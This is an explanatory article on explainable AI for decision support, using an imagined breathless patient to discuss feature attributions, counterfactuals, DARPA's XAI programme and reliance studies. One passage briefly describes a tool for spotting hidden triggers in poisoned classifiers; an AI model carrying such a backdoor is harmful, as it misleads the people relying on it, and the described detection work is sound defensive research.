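# Explainable AI for decision support: what explanations must convey so that a human can judge a machine's reasoning

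## Machine advice and the person who must judge it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into methods that help people understand how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Much of this research is for decision support, in which a machine gives advice or analysis and a person makes the decision. The machine's recommendation is the answer it proposes. An explanation is whatever the machine supplies about why it gives that recommendation or why the person's own judgment is wrong.

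Psychologists were studying advice well before machines gave much of it, and recent experiments with AI borrow their set-up. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls it the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and must decide what to do with it. The judge can ask a colleague how she reached her view and notice if she hesitates, but cannot usefully read the computation of a model with millions of numerical parameters, despite still being responsible for the result.

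American law on medical software rests on this division of labour. Programs that advise health professionals are exempt from regulation as medical devices if they meet four conditions. One condition, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, is that the program must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. A program that analyses medical images fails another of the conditions, so it remains a device however well it explains its recommendations.

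### Machines that their makers do not understand

In their essay *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) wrote that people had "built machines we do not understand". Programmers know each step, but the machine takes billions of them, and the resulting behaviour is not evident from the program. Kleinberg and Mullainathan warn against the tempting assumption that a machine doing people's jobs does them the way people do.

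Their main example is a system that has learned from millions of consumer loan applications which ones a bank should grant. Inside what they call a narrow comfort zone, it does this better than people could. It starts to fail when it is given a few thousand loan histories of complex businesses instead, and nobody can say exactly where the comfort zone ends. Even inside the zone, people ask questions that have no good answer. A refused applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. An executive wants to know whether a system that works in the United Kingdom will work in Brazil, and a data scientist wants to know which new data would improve it.

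These people and the regulator who must approve the system all want different things from an explanation. The person making the decision has a narrower question than any of them, which is whether the recommendation is right in this particular case. Kleinberg and Mullainathan thought that people might never follow such systems step by step, and that a robust sense of when to trust them might be enough. They did not explain how anyone would acquire that sense, but explanations are one proposed way.

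### Heart failure or pneumonia

Suppose an 81-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath. He has had heart failure for years and his ankles are swollen. The physician thinks his heart is failing again, that fluid is backing up into his lungs, and that he needs a diuretic to remove it. A model that has processed his records gives a diagnosis of pneumonia instead, which calls for antibiotics.

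The patient is imaginary, but physicians do confuse these conditions. In *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, Ray, Birolleau and colleagues (2006) followed 514 breathless patients aged 65 or over at a Paris hospital. Emergency physicians missed an important diagnosis in 20% of them and gave inappropriate first treatment to 32%. Of the patients treated inappropriately, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the rest. The study was observational, so some of that gap may reflect patients who were harder to treat, though the association remained after the researchers adjusted for several measures of severity. *Value of arterial blood gas analysis in patients with acute dyspnea* notes that treatment for heart failure may be hazardous to a patient who has pneumonia instead.

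In *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis in emergency department dyspnoea*, Heyman, Ashfaq and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CareNet on 10,315 visits by breathless adults to two Swedish emergency departments. For each patient, it gives probabilities for heart failure, pneumonia, a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease common in smokers), and anything else.

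CareNet's ranking score was 87%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. At the threshold the researchers used for comparisons, it caught 54.1% of the pneumonia cases and correctly cleared 75.8% of the patients without pneumonia. Since only 13.3% of visits were for pneumonia, in 1,000 visits it would flag about 72 patients who had the disease and about 210 who did not. A pneumonia flag would then be right roughly one time in four. The ranking score fell to 69% for patients whose records from the previous year already listed heart failure, COPD and pneumonia, so a physician may well have less reason to trust CareNet's prediction for an 81-year-old with a long medical history.

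The physician and the model also have different evidence. The median patient record in the Swedish data held 1,095 dated events over five years, far more than anyone reads at the start of an emergency visit. But Heyman and colleagues gave the model no free-text notes, heart tracings or images. If the physician had described the patient's ankles only in her notes, such a model would have no record of them. So when the two disagree, either may lack evidence that the other has.

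### Four ways it can turn out

The model's recommendation may be right or wrong, and the physician may follow or reject it. We assume for now that the man has only one of the two conditions.

| | She follows the model | She keeps her own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| He has pneumonia (model right) | He gets antibiotics, as he should | Under-reliance: he gets a diuretic and the infection goes untreated |
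| He has heart failure (model wrong) | Over-reliance: he gets antibiotics and the fluid stays in his lungs | He gets a diuretic, as he should |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the standard terms, defining over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Most of the alarm about AI advice concerns over-reliance, but *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) points out that patients could die if a doctor under-relies on AI by rejecting an accurate diagnosis.

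The physician does not know whether the model's advice is right, so an explanation that only makes the model more persuasive will lead her to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. This reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right in 75% of trials, so a participant who followed all of it would never under-rely but would be wrong in the other 25%. The physician needs an explanation that makes her more likely to accept the advice when it is right and to reject it when it is wrong. Measures of reliance are meant to capture how often people manage this.

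A real patient can fit more than one row. The expert panel in the Paris study traced heart failure to pneumonia in 38 patients, and Ray and colleagues counted treatment as appropriate in such cases only if the physician had treated both conditions. In these cases, showing that the model is right doesn't show that the physician is wrong.

### What the physician might see

Researchers have tried adding many things to a machine's recommendation. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) calls these additions "AI assistance elements", and *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) reproduces its list. Some elements, such as overall accuracy, describe the model as a whole. Others concern a single prediction, and five of these cover most of what a physician is likely to see.

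A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the recommendation. For the breathless man it might be a short bar chart, with a temperature of 38.2°C and a cough medicine collected last week counting towards pneumonia, and the history of heart failure counting against it. One widely known way to produce such a chart is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier without access to its internals. Applied to this patient, it would run as follows:

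1. Describe the patient as a list of simple items, each present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies of the record by removing items at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and note its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the real patient.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum of a few items that reproduces the model's outputs as well as possible, with the closest copies counting most.

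The method looks for the weights w that minimise Σ π(z) · [f(z) − w·z′]². Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, z′ is that copy written as a string of ones and zeros, and π(z) is its closeness to the real patient. A cap on the number of items keeps the result readable. The weights w are the explanation, and they describe the model only near this one patient. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model behaves too irregularly even there, no faithful explanation of this simple form may exist.

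For an image, the attribution is a heat map. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe an experiment, published in *JAMA*, on nearly the same case as the physician's. Clinicians had to diagnose patients with respiratory failure, which they did correctly about 73% of the time unaided. Some of them saw a map of the chest X-ray regions behind the model's ratings. CareNet's version plots the periods and events in the patient's record that weighed most. For one pneumonia patient, the top items were having stopped smoking more than six months earlier and having collected cough medicine. For one heart failure patient, they were drugs for obstructive airway disease, which a physician could easily take as a sign of COPD. The plot only ranks items by importance, so she would have to guess why they mattered to the prediction.

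The model can also present similar past cases. The physician might see three earlier patients whose records resemble this man's, along with each patient's final diagnosis. She can compare them with him and look for the difference that matters. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared such examples with feature attributions in tasks such as guessing whether a person earned more than $50,000, and had participants think aloud as they used each.

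A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the recommendation to change. For example, if the man's temperature had been 36.9°C and he had not taken cough medicine, the model's diagnosis would have been heart failure. The refused loan applicant wanted this kind of explanation. It shows the physician which facts the recommendation depends on, and she can take the temperature again. She can't use it as a plan of action, because lowering the man's temperature would not change what is wrong with him.

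Machine advice often comes with only a confidence figure, a number for how strongly the model favours its answer, such as 0.71 for pneumonia. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) treats a recommendation shown upfront with a confidence indicator as one of three common types of AI assistance. The figure explains little because it gives no reason for the answer. It is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that about 71 in 100 patients with a score of 0.71 have pneumonia. CareNet's probabilities can add up to more than one because a patient may have both pneumonia and heart failure, so a high figure for one does not have to mean a low figure for the other.

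Finally, a written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, for example, that the fever and recent cough point to an infection, and that the patient's weight has not risen as it would if he were retaining fluid. Of the five, it is the closest to what a colleague would offer, but also the least constrained, because a program can write plausible medical prose whether or not those reasons helped produce the answer.

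### Judging the machine, or correcting the person

All of this can serve two quite different purposes, and it is easy to run them together.

One purpose of an explanation is to let a person judge the machine's reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but its explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who knows what the words mean can see that this pattern will not carry over to other text, which the accuracy figure alone would not have shown. A physician could likewise spot the flaw in a model that diagnosed pneumonia because of the patient's ID number.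 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, later built a programme around explanations that help users understand and appropriately trust AI systems.

The other purpose is to show the person what is wrong with her own reasoning. The physician is relying on the swollen ankles and the long history of heart failure, while the bar chart shows a fever and a cough medicine. She can accept every bar and still think that the man has heart failure, because nothing on the chart bears on the ankles, and because people with heart failure catch colds. A remark about her own evidence might change her mind: he started amlodipine three weeks ago, a blood-pressure drug that often makes ankles swell. To produce that remark, a system would need information about her reasons or a way to infer them. None of the five kinds of explanation requires this, although a written rationale could include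 the point if somebody designed the system to look for it. The psychologist Gary Klein has written an essay on this problem.

An explanation can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at the other. Even a perfectly accurate account of how the model arrived at pneumonia could leave the physician's mistake about the ankles uncorrected. The remark about amlodipine would be useful even if the model had reached its own answer through faulty reasoning, because she can check the remark against the man's prescriptions.

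## The DARPA programme: explaining a system's strengths and weaknesses to its user

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid twelve research teams to work on a military version of the physician's problem. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two intended users. One is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to pursue from a system that searches huge collections of video and text and often raises false alarms. The other is an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and has to decide which missions to give it next.

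Gunning and Aha list six things that such a user should be able to say to the machine. For the physician, they would mean the following:

1. "I understand why." She can say what led the model to pneumonia.
2. "I understand why not." She can say why it did not answer heart failure.
3. "I know when you'll succeed." She can name the kinds of patient it usually gets right.
4. "I know when you'll fail." She can name the kinds it gets wrong, such as patients with a long list of earlier heart and lung diagnoses.
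5. "I know when to trust you." She can tell whether she should follow it for the man in front of her.
6. "I know why you erred." After a wrong diagnosis, she can say what went wrong.

A bar chart for one patient helps with "why", but it doesn't list the kinds of patient that the model gets wrong. The programme's idea was that users would build up this knowledge as they worked with the system. In the diagram that Gunning and Aha use, an explanation revises the user's mental model, which is her own picture of how the system works and when it fails. The better mental model improves her performance, and whatever trust or mistrust she began with gives way to appropriate trust. The argument has three premises:

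1. Explanations give users a correct mental model of the system.
2. Users with a correct mental model can foresee when the system will fail.
3. Users who can foresee failures make better use of the system.

The diagram also includes a test of whether users find the explanation satisfying, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A user can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the system.

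### Twelve teams and three strategies

DARPA called for proposals in August 2016, and work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems that could learn from data and explain their outputs. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Gary Klein wrote or co-wrote some of that team's essays. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

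DARPA expected the eleven teams to follow three broad strategies. In the first, deep explanation, developers alter a neural network so that it learns features that people can describe. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. The second was to use interpretable models, whose structure a person can read directly, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. The third was model induction, in which developers experiment on an existing model and infer a simpler one that approximates it. LIME does this for a single prediction. The research company Charles River Analytics added whole concepts to a system's input or removed them, and built a causal model of how the output changed.

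DARPA wanted several strategies because it assumed that more accurate methods tend to be harder to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph in which deep learning is the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees are the least accurate and the easiest to explain. They call the graph "notional", meaning that it shows a common belief rather than measurements. DARPA hoped the programme would offer better choices across this range.

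By the end, the programme's managers were less sure of the trade-off between explainability and accuracy. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the people who ran and evaluated the programme, reports evidence that explainability can improve accuracy. Gunning and colleagues reason that training a system to produce explanations as well as answers gives it more guidance about what to learn. Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, describes one example, Guided Zoom, in his slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*. This technique compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence it relied on in training, and corrects the decision if the two do not match. Turek reports that it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

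These gains show that methods invented for explanation can make a classifier more accurate. But Guided Zoom uses the explanations internally and no person has to read them, so the gains aren't evidence that the most accurate classifier can also be one that people understand. Gunning and colleagues also concede that the benefit may not appear in every case.

DARPA originally asked the psychology team to develop a computational model of explanation and check it against the developers' results. It dropped both tasks, which Gunning and colleagues write proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. Developers therefore still had to recruit people to find out whether an explanation worked.

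DARPA had also planned to test every developer on one of two common problems in the second phase. It then decided that it would learn more by letting the teams explore many different problems, and the Naval Research Laboratory created a scoring system to check that each team had designed its user study well. This choice was reasonable, but the teams tested different explanations of different systems on different tasks, so their results can't be compared to see which of the three strategies explains best. The evidence for the programme's argument has to come from individual experiments, and the most detailed are from Oregon State University.

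### Reward bars and saliency maps

The Oregon State team studied what people without AI training learn from explanations of a game-playing agent. They reported their first experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) and, at greater length, in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point it must attack an object in one quadrant, such as an enemy fort or a friendly town. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. It learned to play by reinforcement learning, trying moves over thousands of games and adjusting to the scores they earned.

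For each situation s and possible move a, the agent estimates a number Q(s,a), the total score it can expect in future if it makes that move, with later points counting for less. It then picks the move with the highest Q. A single number reveals which move the agent prefers but gives no reason. The researchers therefore had it learn a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

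Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a), summed over the six kinds of reward c.

A bar chart of these estimates lets a person compare two moves and see which expected gains and losses led the agent to choose one over the other. The chart is faithful to the agent's reasoning because the agent chooses its move by adding up these numbers.

The other explanation was a saliency map, a kind of feature attribution. The researchers' program changes one property of an object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or altering the object's health by 30%, and recalculates Q_c. The more Q_c changes, the brighter the object appears on the saliency map. How accurately such maps show what drove a decision is a separate question.

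The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They randomly assigned sessions to four groups, which saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its move with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against four basic facts about the agent, each counting for 25% of the score.

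The group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing only one explanation did not produce a significant difference from the group that saw neither. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, participants who had seen reward bars did better on average than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). These results support the first premise, at least if a correct mental model means being able to describe the system.

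The agent also had a weakness, which the researchers called paranoia. During training it sometimes made random moves that hit its friends, so it learned to predict the resulting penalties. The random moves stopped when training ended, but the agent still predicted heavy damage to friends, even for many attacks on enemies. The reward bars showed these predictions to roughly half the participants. Eight people described the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars. The bars therefore seem to have been necessary for noticing the flaw, but most people who saw them still missed it.

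### Describing is easier than predicting

The second premise requires that users be able to foresee what the system will do, which takes more than a good description. Participants predicted each move before seeing its explanation, so their predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions.

Results depended heavily on the situation. At four of the decision points, at least 75% of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. In other situations the agent's choice was counterintuitive, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At one decision point, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, often because they expected the agent to attack a tank that was weak or was threatening a friend.

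At three decision points, participants who saw both explanations made the worst predictions, and those who saw neither made the best. At one of these points, a participant with no explanation reasoned correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and predicted the wrong target. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In the longer version, Anderson and colleagues add that people who saw reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps.

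The researchers acknowledge that participants may have had too little practice, with only 14 decisions and, for most, eight minutes. But this evidence suggests that explanations can improve people's account of a system without helping them predict its behaviour, and the programme's second premise is about prediction.

Radiologists did better in a study that Turek describes. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used an algorithm to look for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. To teach the radiologists why the algorithm reached its decision, the team showed them selected example images instead of heat maps or bars. According to Turek, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition.

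This is in one sense a success for mental models, but it also exposes a gap in the argument. To foresee a failure, a radiologist has to predict the algorithm's answer and also know the right answer, which is what she wanted help with. She could become very good at predicting when the algorithm will answer pneumonia without getting any better at telling which of those patients have it.

She can get round this by learning what kinds of case the system gets wrong. Then she doesn't need to know the answer for this patient, only that he belongs to a group for which the model is unreliable. She need not work this out from explanations, because Heyman and colleagues could tell her directly that CareNet does worse on patients with several earlier heart and lung diagnoses. She might learn more about the model's weaknesses from a table of results for different groups of patients than from a hundred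 bar charts, though only for the groups that somebody thought to check.

### Systems with no stable weaknesses to learn

For a user to form a correct mental model, the system must behave regularly enough for her to learn its strengths and weaknesses. The Charles River team came to doubt that many game-playing agents do. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) conclude that many agents that seem to perform very well are extremely brittle and do not lend themselves to explanation. A brittle agent can play very well until some small feature of the game changes, and then fail. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's loan system had a comfort zone whose limits nobody could locate. A brittle agent has a similar problem, but even a very small change may take it outside its comfort zone. An entirely accurate explanation of why it made a good move today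 could therefore tell a user very little about how it will play tomorrow.

Druce and colleagues found that their causal models allowed rich explanations, but it was not always clear how to present them, and people formed bad mental models of the agents. Mental models can be hard to change. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier six-week study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted how interruptible managers were. Explanations cleared up some misconceptions, but the overall structure of participants' mental models stayed the same.

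One response is to fit the explanation to the user. Druce and colleagues concluded that explanations must be highly tailored to their scenario. *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), an article in the defence trade magazine JED, reports that Druce was by then developing a system that gives generalists and AI specialists different explanations. Tailoring could improve how explanations are presented, but it won't make a brittle agent more robust.

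The Oregon State team tried changing the agent. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues speculate that people struggled to form a coherent model of the tank because the tank had no coherent model of its own. It had learned how many points each move was worth, but not how to predict what would happen next. For a new game based on *StarCraft II*, they built an agent that predicts how both players' moves will change the situation and searches a tree of possible futures. A user can follow parts of this tree to see what the agent predicted.

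A small study compared explanations with and without the tree, using two groups of 11 people. Those who had the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. Ten people with the tree made at least one such remark, compared with five without it. This suggests that the tree gave people more to think about, but it does not show that they understood the agent better. The researchers did not test whether the remarks were correct, and one category included remarks that the explanation was confusing.

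### Looking for the agent's mistakes

The researchers saw these participants struggling to understand the agent while also having to invent a procedure for doing so. The team decided to supply the procedure by adapting the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from what they had done.

In the adapted version, a facilitator explains the domain and the agent's objective. The reviewers then go through the agent's decisions one at a time. For each, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, and a reviewer states what happened, why, and what she learned. After the last decision, she draws lessons from all of them together.

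In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this on 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same explanation, part of the agent's search tree, and had to find faults in the agent's reasoning. The researchers used ten faults that the agent had produced naturally, but exaggerated those that were hard to see. In one fault, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, when the opponent had a single building that could produce only one.

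Half the participants worked through the explanation however they liked. The others followed the review. They answered questions about why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, and they had to finish each row of the tree before going on to another.

| Average per participant | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
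| Share of reports that matched a fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues write that the review made people almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but this figure is an odds ratio. People who used the review found about three times the share of faults, which is still a large effect for a change that added nothing to the explanation.

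The figures without the review are more troubling for the programme's argument. Participants found about one fault in twelve, even with a detailed explanation. They knew the game and knew that the agent was going to lose. The researchers had told them to look for problems, had chosen two decisions because of their faults, and had allowed up to 40 minutes for each. A physician in an emergency department has none of these advantages. Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults.

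The experiment has two limitations. Every participant received an explanation, so the results don't show how much the explanations contributed. And some reports that matched none of the ten faults may have identified real weaknesses, since the researchers had told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one.

Dodge and colleagues concluded from this that using an explanation is a form of learning, and that researchers should think of explainable AI as a kind of education. This substantially changes the first premise. If they are right, an explanation gives a user a correct mental model only when she also has time, practice and a good method for studying it.

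People whose job is to find faults can meet those conditions more easily. Turek describes a Carnegie Mellon tool for examining "poisoned" classifiers, whose training somebody has tampered with so that a hidden trigger causes wrong predictions. Users could generate images to reveal possible triggers and then test them. According to Turek, people with the tool outperformed the automated systems available as of September 2020. The comparison doesn't show how well people would have done without the tool, but it suggests that explanations may be more useful to someone inspecting a system before anyone relies on it than to someone deciding a single case in a hurry.

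### From understanding to better decisions

None of the Oregon State experiments described here measured whether people made better decisions because of what they had learned, so we have to look at the whole programme to settle the third premise. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for example on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk.

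Turek lists the main lessons without giving the size of any effect. Some are about what people like or trust, for example, that users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only provide decisions. This preference does not show whether the explanations help anyone to decide correctly.

Another lesson is that an explanation improves people's performance only if the task is hard enough for them to need it. This fits the results at the decision points where people predicted the tank's move without an explanation. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can also make performance worse, as it apparently did for the people who had both reward bars and saliency maps. Turek adds that measures can change over time, so a result from somebody's first hour with a system may not hold after a month.

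The lesson most relevant to the third premise is that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, and particularly valuable for edge cases, the unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. If "helpful" means that people reject more wrong advice, then explanations reduce over-reliance where it does harm. But people might also rate an explanation as more helpful when the machine has done something odd, and Turek's list doesn't make clear which meaning is intended. The list also doesn't compare users who could foresee failures with users who could not, a comparison necessary to test the third premise. The premise may well be true, since it is hard to see how knowing when a machine will fail could make people use it worse, but it is more an assumption behind the programme's lessons than a finding. Later experiments that measured the accuracy of people's decisions have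 had mixed results.

The last lesson is that letting users advise a system can increase their trust in it, and this may matter for decisions too. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a self-driving system that could take advice from its user in the form of written rules. Turek reports that this increased trust significantly more than explanations alone did. He also reports that the advice made the car safer, so at least some of the extra trust may have been appropriate.

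In the programme's original list of questions, the user asks how to correct an error. The matching statement, "I know why you erred", covers only understanding the error. Correction could be more useful to the physician. If the model has no record of the man's swollen ankles, a perfect explanation would at best show that they played no part in its recommendation. If the model accepted new information from her, she could add the swelling and see whether it still recommended treating him for pneumonia.

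## Answering why: contrasts, causes and counterfactuals

If the physician asks why the model diagnosed pneumonia, many answers would be true but most would be useless to her, since the output may depend on any event in the man's record and on every patient in the training data. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. He thought developers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

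Miller draws four main conclusions. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes selected from many. They find causes more convincing than probabilities. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, so a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

An explanation can satisfy people without helping them decide. When the physician is deciding whether to follow the model, a calibrated confidence figure may be more useful than a satisfying explanation about the man's cough, even though the figure gives no causes.

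### Pneumonia rather than what?

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one answer rather than a named alternative. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the answer the fact and the alternative the foil. In one of his examples, the question is why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

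Some of the evidence about the breathless man has the same defect. He is 81, and old age makes both pneumonia and heart failure more likely. Suppose that a model adds up points for each diagnosis and chooses the one with the higher total. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Input | Points for pneumonia | Points for heart failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 81 | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
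| Temperature 38.2°C | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Cough medicine last week | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Earlier heart failure | −0.1 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

A bar chart for pneumonia alone would have his age at the top, but age hardly matters in the last column. The model chose pneumonia rather than heart failure because the fever and the cough medicine outweighed his medical history. The Oregon State reward bars let people compare two moves in the same way. Miller complains that most systems built to answer contrastive questions don't find the difference between the two cases, and that two complete explanations are no substitute for it.

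A contrastive explanation can also be much shorter than a complete one. To explain why a program labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs. Explaining why it chose beetle over every other creature would also require mentioning the wings, the eyes and the lack of a stinger.

All this depends on using the right foil, which is the physician's own diagnosis. For Miller, the foil is what the person expected, and naming it shows which part of the model they don't understand. If the system instead used its own second choice, which might be COPD, it would explain why it preferred pneumonia to a disease the physician never suspected. Using "anything except pneumonia" as the foil is no better, because Lipton showed that the answer would then have to include every cause.

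The system has to find out what that diagnosis is. It could ask her to enter it, or infer it from her order for a diuretic. Miller warns that getting a foil from people may be difficult or even infeasible, but it is fairly easy in a hospital where physicians already record their working diagnosis. Researchers have since tested whether contrastive explanations can correct people's mistakes.

The physician may also have a different kind of contrast in mind. Miller describes how the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts between properties, objects and times. The physician might ask why the model diagnosed pneumonia rather than heart failure. She might ask why it diagnosed pneumonia in this man but heart failure an hour ago in a woman with the same swollen ankles. Or she might ask why it diagnosed pneumonia in this man today but heart failure in March. Similar past cases could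 help answer the question about the woman, but only if the system includes patients whose diagnosis was different.

### How people choose among causes

People select causes in ways that can mislead them. In one experiment, psychologists described a patient with two symptoms. One disease would explain both, while two other diseases would explain one each. Participants tended to find the single disease a more satisfying explanation until they had considerable evidence that the pair was more probable.

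The physician faces a similar choice. Heart failure accounts for both the breathlessness and the swollen ankles. Pneumonia accounts only for the breathlessness, so the swelling needs another cause, such as the amlodipine. This makes the model's diagnosis of pneumonia harder to accept even if it is right, and an explanation that covers only the fever and the cough does not help, because it leaves the swelling unexplained.

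Once the physician hears about the amlodipine, she could make the opposite mistake and dismiss heart failure altogether, even though it and the drug could both be making his ankles swell. Psychologists call this discounting. People who learn that it rained overnight, for example, tend to stop believing that the sprinkler made the lawn wet, although both may have done so.

Listeners also think of conditions that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a system explains that a driver is over the alcohol limit because he drank six units. Someone who remembers that he had just eaten a large meal may doubt the conclusion, and a single such exception can stop people from drawing an inference they would otherwise find obvious. An explanation that gives one cause may therefore have to add whether the conditions it depends on hold in this case.

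Miller allows that a system meant to gain trust might do better to give a less likely but more convincing explanation. This would be a bad policy for decision support, because persuasion alone increases over-reliance.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes an input that would have produced a different output, the foil. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) formally defined this idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were thinking mainly of people subject to automated decisions, such as a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000.

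Let f be the model, x the actual inputs and y′ the output that the person wanted or expected. The nearest counterfactual is the altered input x′ that gives the output y′ while differing from x as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues measure the difference like this:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, summed over the inputs k.

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median distance between people's values for that input and the input's median value. Dividing a change by MAD_k measures its size relative to the usual variation between people.

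Here is an example with an invented model that has only two inputs, the patient's temperature T and his level C of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood. The model calculates

s = 2(T − 37.7) + 0.02(C − 70)

and diagnoses pneumonia if s is above zero and heart failure otherwise. The man has a temperature of 38.2°C and a protein level of 120 mg/L, so s = 1 + 1 = 2. Say that the median absolute deviations are 0.5°C and 40 mg/L. The physician's own diagnosis supplies the target, which is s = 0. Three changes would reach it:

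| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature down to 37.2°C | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 |
| Protein down to 20 mg/L | 1 − 1 = 0 | 100/40 = 2.5 |
| Temperature down to 37.7°C and protein down to 70 mg/L | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5/0.5 + 50/40 = 2.25 |

The change in temperature is the smallest. The explanation is that if the man's temperature had been 37.2°C, with everything else the same, the model would have diagnosed heart failure.

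For a model with many inputs, a computer has to search for x′. Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where a larger λ gives more weight to reaching the target y′. In this example, the search would stop at 37.45°C with λ = 1, where s is still 0.5, and at 37.225°C with λ = 10, where s is 0.05. They keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of distance greatly affects the counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. When they used a distance that ignored how widely each input varies, some counterfactuals had grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation produced sensible values. For the two black students among their five examples, the changes needed to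 get an average predicted score included being white, so the predictions depended on race.

Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the output depends. Similarly, the breathless man's protein level supplied half of his score, yet the nearest counterfactual leaves it out. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals may often be more helpful than the single nearest one.

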